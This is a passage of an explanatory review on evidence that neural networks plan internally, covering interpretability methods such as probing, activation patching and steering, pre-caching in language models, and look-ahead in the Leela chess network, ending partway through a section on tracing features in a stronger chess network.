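# Evidence that neural networks plan ahead internally, and whether they represent the options they reject

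## What would count as planning inside a network, and how it is tested

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out what it and later actions would lead to. Many game-playing programs plan with a search procedure that their programmers wrote. For example, MuZero, a game-playing agent from 2020, runs Monte Carlo tree search over a model of its environment and picks the action with the best long-run result.

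A neural network by itself contains no such procedure. It is a long chain of arithmetic in many layers, and training adjusts its numerical settings (the weights) until the outputs are good. Training rewards the right move or the right next word, however the network arrives at it. Researchers have nevertheless found signs that some networks work out later steps internally before they act. The main cases are a chess network, an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and language models that write rhyming verse. Planning that stays in a network's internal numbers and never appears in the text it writes is called latent planning.

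It is harder to tell whether such a network represents several possible courses of action or only the one it will take. The output, such as a move or a word, shows only the option the network chose. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network, and decide beforehand what they would need to find there.

### What happens between input and output

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) per forward pass, then runs again with that token added to the text. Activations are the numbers the network computes during a forward pass. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". For each token in the prompt, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, which changes from layer to layer. By the last layer, the list at "of" yields "Rome" as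 the next word.

Language models and the chess network are transformers, which keep one such running list, called the residual stream, for each position of the input. A position is a token in a language model and a square of the board in the chess network. Every layer adds its result to the residual stream, and components called attention heads move information from one position to another. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that when a language model completes "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign, where later layers produce the answer.

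The Sokoban agent is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next. The methods below work on that state in much the same way.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can learn what a network represents by reading its activations, and learn which of those representations it uses by changing the activations and measuring how the output changes.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the answer to an arithmetic problem out of 1,000 possible numbers. The probes did well only at the equals sign, from the sixteenth of the model's 32 layers onwards, and the team concluded that this is where the answer first appears in the network.

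The logit lens needs no training. It passes intermediate activations through the model's own output layer, which normally converts the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. This gives roughly the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that depth. Lincroft and colleagues apply it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the activations at "Tower". Later layers may change this ranking, and information they use may not show up as a word at all.

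Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from a run on an altered input. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The basic experiment takes three forward passes. The first, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", gives "Paris", and the second, on "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation alone was enough to change the answer.

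Patching can also test which activations a network relies on to produce its output. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) put activations from a slightly altered chess position into a run on the original position and measured how much the odds the network gave the correct move fell. The alteration has to be small but relevant to the choice of move. If the two inputs differ everywhere, most of the activations differ too, and the patch can't show which differences matter.

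Ablation tests what a component does by setting its contribution to zero or to a neutral value. The neutral value may be an average, a random number or an activation from another input, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). Nikankin and colleagues set the contribution of every component outside a small group to its average over many arithmetic prompts. By their measure, the small group accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

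Steering adds a vector to a network's activations to push it towards a given behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) steered a Sokoban agent with the vector a probe uses to recognise "the agent will never step here again", adding it to the activations for certain squares to see whether the agent's route changed. Too strong a push takes the activations outside their normal range, and a change in behaviour is then weak evidence of how the network normally works. For the same reason, an intervention needs a control, such as a random vector of equal size or the same edit in another place.

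### Log odds

Many interventions shift a probability, and researchers often report the shift in log odds. For a probability p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If the network gives the correct move a probability of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log odds are 0. If an ablation then lowers the log odds by 1.5, the probability falls to 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. A drop of 1.88 would lower it to 13%.

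The same fall of 1.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of 90% to about 67%, but lowers 99% only to about 96%. In both cases, the odds shrink by a factor of about 4.5. The log-odds scale is useful because it shows changes that look trivial as percentages. When the probability drops from 99% to 96%, the chance of a wrong move more than quadruples.

### The case for shallow heuristics

Before this research, many people in the field thought that networks simply learned a vast collection of shallow rules of thumb, each triggered by some feature of the present input. In chess, for example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network can learn to recognise this "fork" without computing any later moves. Jenner and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that networks with a residual stream tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits.

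The arithmetic study gives this view some of its best support. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the procedure behind correct answers and found single neurons that respond to patterns in the numbers, rather than anything like the column subtraction that children learn. One neuron becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Several such increases, from unrelated rules, combine to give 158 the highest score as the answer to 226 − 68. The team calls this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for high performance, and the team matched 91% of the most important ones to a rule that a person can describe.

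The finding shows that a correct answer is poor evidence of a general procedure. It does not show that planning never occurs, because the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier and a one-step sum gives a network little occasion to plan. Findings about one network also cannot be assumed to hold for another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Slight changes to the training settings or the starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same data, and some networks ran several of them in parallel.

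### A fork in a maze

Suppose a network receives a picture of a maze and outputs one move for an agent at a fork. The left corridor reaches the exit after six squares, and the right corridor reaches it after ten. The network correctly outputs "left". At least four mechanisms would produce that move.

| Mechanism | What the activations encode before the turn | Why the output is "left" |
|---|---|---|
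| A stored rule | No later squares | Training has tied forks of this appearance to "left" |
| One route traced | The six squares of the left corridor | The traced route reaches the exit |
| Both routes traced | The squares of both corridors | Some other cause, such as the stored rule |
| Both routes traced and scored | The squares of both corridors, and a length for each | Six is less than ten |

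*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) uses a left turn at a junction to illustrate that several internal processes can produce the same visible action. Observing more behaviour helps only a little. A stored rule should fail in unfamiliar mazes, but a network with a great many stored rules will seldom fail. The Sokoban agent plays better when given extra time to compute before its first move, as a planner would. Bush and colleagues still regarded that as an incomplete answer, because complex heuristics might have the same effect.

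What people mean by "the network plans" can be any of five claims:

1. A probe can read later steps from the activations.
2. Those activations affect the present choice.
3. The network produced them by working out consequences.
4. The activations encoded more than one course.
5. The network compared the courses, and one lost on the comparison.

A represented alternative is an available course of action that the network does not take, but whose later steps its activations encode before the choice. A rejected alternative is a represented alternative that is not chosen because the network compared its consequences with those of the chosen course. The right-hand corridor is a represented alternative in the last two rows of the table, but a rejected alternative only in the last row.

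### The evidence that each claim needs

To show that later steps can be read from a network's activations, researchers train a probe on them and compare it with a baseline. They need the baseline because the picture of the maze already contains both corridors, so a capable probe could trace the route by itself. For the baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of the chess network with random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained network's activations, the network has computed some of the information about later steps.

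A probe may find information in a network's activations that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network on examples whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read the tense of other sentences from its activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on ordinary examples and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When they started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61%. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeats the warning for language models.

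To show that a network uses information about a later step, researchers therefore have to intervene on the activations that encode it. In the maze, they could patch in activations from a run in which a wall blocks the fifth square of the left corridor. If the network then turns right, information about that square influences the turn.

Even this doesn't show where the information came from. The network may have traced the corridor square by square, or it may have learned a long rule, such as going left when the maze has this shape and the fifth square is free. Both depend on the fifth square, so the patch would disrupt both. A commenter on Jenner's post about the chess research raised this objection and called the rival mechanism multi-move pattern recognition. Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A rule for one exact position can be extended to its mirror image, then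 to other pieces, and so on until it becomes a general procedure. He placed the chess network somewhere between these extremes.

An agent might also rely on stored predictions. Sion mentions successor representations, which record the states that tend to follow a given state. These let the agent choose quite flexibly without having to trace a route at the moment of choosing.

Researchers need evidence about the process to tell whether a network works out a path or recalls a stored one. If it traces a corridor from the fork, the nearer squares should become readable before the farther ones, or after them if it works back from the exit. Damaging its representation of an intermediate square should disrupt its representations of the squares that depend on it. The mechanism should also work on layouts unlike those in training. None of these signs is decisive alone, and in Jenner's view there may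 be no sharp line between working out a path and recalling it.

A network may work out the consequences of taking only one corridor, so showing that it also represents the alternative requires separate evidence. The direct test changes the untaken right-hand corridor, keeps the left-hand corridor and the turn the same, and checks whether the activations change accordingly. A probe that decodes the untaken route provides weaker evidence, because that route can be inferred from the chosen one. Failing to decode an alternative also proves little unless the researchers have shown that their probe would have detected one. In a well-known 2007 study, Johnson and Redish recorded cells in the hippocampus of rats at difficult choice points in a maze. The position they decoded from those cells moved ahead of the animal, sometimes down one route and then down another. Sion takes this as a reason to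 look for something similar in artificial networks, but warns against assuming the same mechanism there.

This claim can be true even if the earlier ones are not. A network could encode both corridors as a by-product of processing the picture, use neither encoding, and turn left by following a rule. So a network can represent an alternative without having rejected it.

To show that a network compares its options, researchers need evidence about the scores it gives them. Suppose they find where the network encodes the lengths of the left and right corridors, which are six and ten. If they change only the ten to a four, the network should turn right. If they change it to a twelve, the network should still turn left. The length at which it switches should also depend on the other corridor, so if they change only the left-hand length to twelve, the network should turn right even though the right-hand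 length is still ten. A fixed rule such as "go right if the right-hand corridor is shorter than five" would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

Researchers may be able to steer a network onto the longer route by adding a vector to its activations. This would show that the network follows that route once its activations represent it, but not that they represented it before the researchers added the vector.

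### Look-ahead, search and three conditions for planning

Jenner and colleagues distinguish look-ahead from search. Look-ahead means using representations of later steps, on at least one course of action, to choose the present step, while search means working out several courses and comparing them. The team claims that its chess network looks ahead, but did not test whether it searches.

Jenner's post describes a case between the two. A network might follow one promising line, find that it ends badly, and fall back on a "safe" move without examining where that move leads. In the maze, the network would trace the right-hand corridor, find that it ends at a wall, and turn left by default. Its activations would then represent only the future along the corridor it did not take. But the right-hand corridor would not be a rejected alternative in the full sense, because the network never traced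 the left-hand one for comparison.

The chess experiments cover positions with a single clearly best line of play, because researchers must know which future moves to look for when they train a probe. But such positions are probably poor places to find representations of alternative moves.

Bush and colleagues define planning itself. Earlier definitions assumed an agent with an explicit model of its world, as MuZero has. The Sokoban agent is "model-free", which means that its design includes no such model, so they dropped that requirement and kept the prediction of consequences, by whatever means. A plan, for them, is a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

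- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

Their tests follow the conditions closely. They probe for concepts that a plan would need, such as which direction the agent will push a box off a given square. They then watch how the decoded plan develops and look for bad plans that the agent avoids or improves. Finally, they steer the agent by editing the plan. The evidence for evaluation is the weakest of the three because it rests largely on reading examples of plans that change, whereas the probes and steering produce success rates to compare with a baseline.

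As worded, the conditions do not require an agent to hold two plans at the same time. An agent could meet all of them by forming one plan, finding a wall in the way and changing the plan. Whether the earlier plan counts as a rejected alternative would depend on whether the network dropped it after comparing it with its replacement or only because it did not work.

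## When future words can be read off without any plan

Several teams have decoded later tokens, or properties of a whole answer, from a language model's activations before the model wrote them, even though training scores every forward pass on how well it predicts the next token. Some researchers have called this planning, but the decoding alone supports only the first and weakest of the five claims, that a probe can read later steps from the activations.

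### Future Lens

In an early test, Pal, Sun and colleagues (*Future Lens*, 2023) took the activations of GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers, at a single token and layer, and tried to recover what the model would write several tokens later. For example, given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The activations at "in" must lead to "New", but they might also contain "York" and "City".

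The team tried linear probes and a form of activation patching. For the patching, they copied the activations at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about", and checked whether the model now wrote "New York City". The most successful version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors the team had trained to draw out the later token.

At best, this method matched GPT-J's later output more than 48% of the time. A baseline based only on how often tokens occur in pairs scored 20.1% for the token after the next one. For names of several tokens, accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% at one, two and three tokens beyond the next. The method worked best on the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the last layer. Accuracy also depended heavily on how predictable the text was. For the token after next, it was 26% where the model had little confidence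 in its next token and 95% where it was almost certain.

These figures come from favourable conditions. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. When they tested for "York", they had already added "New" to the altered run, so the copied activations did not have to supply the whole phrase. In the original run, the model may predict "York" without using the activations at "in", because by then it can read "New" and "Madison Square Garden". The experiment shows that the information was present and that the model's later layers could turn it into the right word, but Pal and colleagues did not call this planning.

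### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token might hold information about later ones. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes some features because they will help it predict later tokens, even though they don't help with the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones. For instance, if a story is set in a harbour, that fact helps predict the next word and also makes "ship" more likely ten words later.

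Pre-caching is possible because later positions read from earlier ones through attention. An error at the ninth token can therefore lead training to change what the model computes at the third. Write ℓ_j for the loss (the prediction error) at position j, and θ_i for the weights as the model uses them at position i. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i. The terms with j > i change the computation at position i to improve a later prediction, and only they can train the model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues called training without the j > i terms myopic training. A myopic model can still use any breadcrumbs at earlier positions, so the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss.

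They first built a task in which pre-caching should pay. At each step n, a small transformer receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) · x_n.

When the switch is 0, the answer is the current number, and when it is 1, the answer is the sum of ten sines, one from each of the previous ten steps. The value sin(10x_n) is never useful at step n, but a two-layer network does far better if it computes each sine as the number arrives than if it has to compute all ten at once.

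The ordinary networks computed the sines early. After the first layer, a linear probe could read sin(10x_n) at step n. The probe could not have computed the sine from x, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation. With p at 0.3, the ordinary network's loss was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, while always outputting zero would give a loss of 1.26. With p at 0.01, there is a roughly 90% chance that no later step uses a given sine, but the ordinary network's loss was still only 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic one.

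Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache, but pre-caching alone is not planning. The inputs in this task are random and the network's outputs don't affect them, so the network has no course of action to choose.

### How much language models pre-cache

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, a gap of 0.12, which means the ordinary model typically gave the right token a probability about 13% higher.

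A third model, which could see only the current token, had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier tokens therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, about 94%, without any training signal to prepare for later tokens. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but fell behind as the text grew longer.

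The team also measured how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model gave up to prepare for later tokens. They trained another network only to predict the next token and had it read the activations at earlier positions from the finished ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model had given up very little. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in models of this size.

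They then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million upwards, the gap grew with size, and they judged that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest models. This comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2 because training the larger models from scratch on their dataset was impractical, so they continued from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training. Even the largest model is small by current standards.

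A later experiment found a bigger role for pre-caching, even in a tiny model. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained four-layer transformers on simple children's stories. The myopic models reached a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53, a gap six times as large as the one for GPT-2. The models, the texts and the amount of training all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear which difference explains the larger gap. Grammatical features such as parts of speech were about equally easy to decode from both kinds of model, so pre-caching must have helped with something other than simple syntax.

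Rofin and colleagues identified another reason a network may represent information it has no immediate use for, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others where it is not. In a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, they found that both circuit sharing and pre-caching helped the network represent squares with no bearing on the next legal move. A probe can therefore find a feature that is useless at that position even if training never favoured it as preparation for later ones.

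### Which features reveal later tokens in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model myopically is expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues instead estimated from the finished model whether each feature mainly affects the next token or later ones. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits the activations into thousands of separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They then found passages where a feature was strongly active, ablated it at that token, and measured how far the model's predictions changed over the tokens that followed. Their measure is

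Q = (total change in the predictions after the next token) / (change in the prediction of the next token).

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and the later ones by 0.1 in total, Q is 0.5. A feature with a low Q mostly affects the next prediction, while one with a high Q is probably pre-cached for later ones. Among the 14,565 features analysed, one for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011. A feature for programming terms related to class and method definitions had the highest Q, above 13,000. Features for code and formal structure were unusually common at both extremes.

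The team next trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the activations at one token, much as Pal and colleagues had done. For every feature, they measured how close its direction was to the directions that these maps relied on most. If pre-cached features made later tokens decodable, features with a high Q should have been closest. Instead, Q and closeness were negatively correlated at every distance they tried. The maps relied more on features that help predict the next token, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

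Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that look-ahead in language models comes from such overlap and not from implicit planning. Their evidence for overlap is stronger than their evidence against planning. Their linear maps may have missed some pre-cached information, since Pal and colleagues had recovered far more with a trained prompt than with linear methods. A few features that encode a plan on rare occasions would also barely change a correlation across thousands of features.

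A more basic difficulty is that a plan can be useful immediately. A model that is about to write "an owl" has to settle on "owl" before it can choose "an" over "a". A feature for "owl" would then help with the next token, so it would have a low Q and survive myopic training. Planning can therefore occur without pre-caching, and the sine task shows that the reverse is also possible.

### Predicting a whole answer from the prompt

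Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead than a few tokens. They trained small probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six properties of the coming answer:

- its length in tokens;
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution;
- which animal would appear in a story;
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning;
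- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct;
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth.

Dong and colleagues tested four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models. The probes predicted the four properties with fixed categories better than random guessing, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the actual values. The probes also kept some of their accuracy on prompts from a different dataset. Dong and colleagues treat this kind of success as sufficient for what they call response planning.

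However, a prompt can reveal a lot about its answer. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe that detects the kind of request or the difficulty of the question will therefore predict length and correctness fairly well, and comparing the probe with random guessing cannot distinguish this from planning. The team also had the models always write their most probable token, so the prompt determined the entire answer, and every property of the answer could in principle be computed from the prompt. The probes show that some of these properties are also easy to compute from the activations.

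Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for the story animal and for correctness at later points in the answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model first outlines its answer, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the overall goal. But they had trained these probes on activations from the prompt, so accuracy may have dipped partly because the model encodes the same information differently once it is writing.

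### The counting objection

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to treating successful decoding as planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens from its present activations, because the present number determines all the later ones. But the model only needs to add two each time. A model that always outputs the same word is just as predictable and doesn't need a plan either. They reserve the term "latent planning" for cases where a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it.

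They backed the objection with a test of the story animals. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal, then kept the stories with the four most common animals. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and blind guessing among four animals would score at most about 0.25, so the earlier result held up.

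Next they tested whether the model used the information the probe had found. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and patched the second prompt's activations into the last token of the first, at every layer. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. Every model they tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

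The patch replaced only one position, so the model could still use the rest of the first prompt. Its choice of animal may depend on several positions together. Hanna and Ameisen note that a strong effect might require changing every relevant feature, and that the intervention worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the other models. The result is evidence against a plan stored at the last token of the prompt, where the probe had read the animal, but it does not rule out a plan spread across the prompt.

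The stories also give reason for doubt. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written "small, curious" before settling on a fox.

### What survives the objection

The counting example shows that a probe's ability to predict a word is not enough to conclude that the model chose the word in advance. It does not refute the decoding results. Activations do carry information about later tokens and whole answers, and a probe can use it to forecast what a model will write even if the model has no plan. The evidence for pre-caching also still holds, because it rests on changes to training as well as probes.

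These decoding experiments are also poorly suited to finding alternatives the model represented but didn't write, because the researchers train their probes to predict what the model goes on to write. The animal probe assigns a probability to each of the four animals. But if it gives 60% to a fox and 30% to a rabbit, the model may have represented both, or it may have represented only one that the probe can't identify reliably.

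## Looking ahead along one line of play in a chess network

Chess suits this research better than free text because many positions have a single best continuation. Jenner and colleagues used such positions to test whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine, relies on information about later moves when choosing the current one.

### Leela's policy network

The full engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and replies, then plays the move it has visited most often. The network guides this search with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for every legal move, and the value output estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and used only the policy output, so the network had to choose its move in one forward pass.

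Search still shaped the network's training. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela networks learn from games the engine plays against itself with the search switched on. If the search makes 70% of its visits to one move, training pushes the network's probability for that move towards 70%. The network in these experiments learned from games an earlier network produced. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) stress in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that such a network only approximates the results of a search. It may do so by looking ahead or applying very good rules of thumb.

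The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model. It has one token position for each of the 64 squares. Every layer has 24 attention heads, which can carry information between any two squares in either direction. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activations on its source square, where the piece starts, and its target square, where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would represent future moves on their source or target squares too.

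The original network receives the last eight board positions. The team fine-tuned it to use only the current position, because otherwise they would have had to invent a plausible history for every altered position. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original.

The network plays well even without search. A bot using a slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Sandmann and colleagues tested the network Jenner's team studied on the same site, with some randomness in its opening moves, and measured ratings of roughly 2100 to 2300. Such ratings depend heavily on the opponents. Miłosz and colleagues cite another chess network that was rated 2895 against people on Lichess but 2299 in a tournament between engines.

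### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded principal variation (the best sequence of moves for both sides). They counted each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the first, third and fifth moves and the opponent the second and fourth.

The running example is a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. The capture takes the pawn off the h-file, the column where the black king stands. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Without the rook move, the knight move would only lose a knight.

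To select positions like this one, where simple rules were unlikely to find the answer, the team filtered puzzles using a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50%, because there is no reason to expect a network that misses the solution to represent it. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

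Activation patching also required an altered version of each puzzle's board, with one small but decisive difference. The team generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept an alteration only if it cut the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also dropped alterations that made the position much better for the player, since these often create a different, stronger move. From the rest, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least.

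In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's target square and the black king. A piece there blocks the rook's check, so the sacrifice no longer works.

This procedure treats the weak network as a stand-in for shallow rules of thumb. But the full network has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could also respond to the alteration by using better rules of thumb that the weak network was too small to learn.

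### Patching the squares of future moves

Jenner and colleagues patched every square at every layer, one at a time, and recorded how far the log odds of the winning move fell.

In the early layers, patching the altered square (h6 in the knight puzzle) has the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, the third move's target square (h4) becomes important. In the late layers, the first move's target square (g6) matters most, because the network computes the move's score from it.

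At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that were neither altered nor the target of the first or third move. These maxima averaged only 0.55.

The result shows that the network's choice depends on information at h4, but not what that information is. The rook can already move to h4 in the starting position, so the activations there might encode only that a rook can reach the king's column. The team used other experiments to examine where the information goes and what it represents.

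### Heads that link future moves to the present one

An attention head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and the weight sets how much information the head carries from the first square to the second. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was on the pair that runs from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, that pair is h4 to g6.

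The team then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Removing just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights can change its choice of move. The head's position in layer 12 also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most just before that layer and the first move's square dominates after it. But zeroing the single weight has a smaller effect in most puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

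Other heads appear to trace the consequences of future moves. By inspecting attention patterns, the team found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow a bishop's lines and 29 that follow a rook's. They call these piece-movement heads. To compute what a rook would do on h4, the network could use the rook heads to carry information between h4 and the squares the rook would attack.

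To test this, the team stopped the attention heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. They left open the link to the piece's starting square, so the network could still represent the move itself. In the knight puzzle, they would stop the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except d4, which should prevent the network from using the fact that the rook gives checkmate.

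The measurements covered only puzzles with more than three moves in the principal variation, so that the third move had further consequences. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information from a random square, had little effect.

This is the study's best evidence that the network works out consequences. No rook stands on h4 when the network chooses its move, yet in puzzles like this one the choice depends on information flowing from the square a piece will later occupy, along the lines it could move on from there. The evidence is still indirect, because piece-movement heads probably also do simpler work on the current position, and blocking them disrupts that work too.

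### Reading the third move with a probe

The link through L12H12 suggested a design for a probe. An attention head compares two squares by multiplying their activations with learned matrices, and Jenner and colleagues built a probe that does the same. Write h_y for the activations on square y, and t₁ and t₃ for the target squares of the first and third moves. The probe computes

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t₁} + c),

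where U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned constant. The formula gives each of the 64 squares a score for how well it matches the first move's target square, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe starts from g6 and should give h4 the highest probability. A second probe of the same form then starts from h4 and should pick out d4, the rook's source square.

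The team trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, while guessing among the 64 squares would give less than 2%. This suggests that a little of the answer is easy to read from the board itself, but most of it depends on what the network has learned.

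An untrained network is a fairly weak baseline because a trained network also computes many facts about the current position, such as which squares each side attacks, and a probe could combine these to predict the third move. Activations from a trained network that fails the puzzles would be a stricter baseline. The probe's high accuracy is therefore stronger evidence when combined with the patching and ablation results than on its own.

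### Longer lines and different kinds of position

*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight puzzle is type 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In type 123, all three moves land on different squares.

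The importance of a future square varied widely between puzzle types. The table shows this for the fifth move in three types that all begin with a capture on the first move's square.

| Type | What happens on moves three to five | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the third move, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
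| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece the opponent has just moved | Very small |

The third move showed the same order, and the seventh roughly followed it. L12H12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first in types 11223 and 11234. Cruz concludes that the network applies similar mechanisms at different distances into the future. But the pattern has exceptions. In type 12334, for example, the head mostly linked the third move to the first, although a link from the fifth would have fit the pattern.

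The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe identified the square only slightly better than a probe on a network with random weights. Cruz divided the seven-move puzzles, of which there were about 2,200, into types, and some groups were too small to analyse.

L12H12 also does more to link future moves to the first when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, does more when it doesn't. The network therefore seems to have several routes, each specialised for certain kinds of position, and L12H12 is prominent in sacrifices that lead to mate.

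### Tracing features in a stronger network

The earlier experiments started from the known solution and tested the squares it involved. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead started from the network's own features. They studied BT4, a stronger Leela network that also has 15 layers. Without search, BT4 solves 97% of mate-in-two puzzles and 71% of mate-in-five puzzles.

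They trained auxiliary networks to approximate each layer of BT4 with thousands of features, of which only 30 are active on a square at a time. Some features have a clear meaning, such as "an opposing knight stands here". To trace a move, they ablated the active features one by one and kept those that most affected the move's probability. They then linked two features if ablating one noticeably changed the other.

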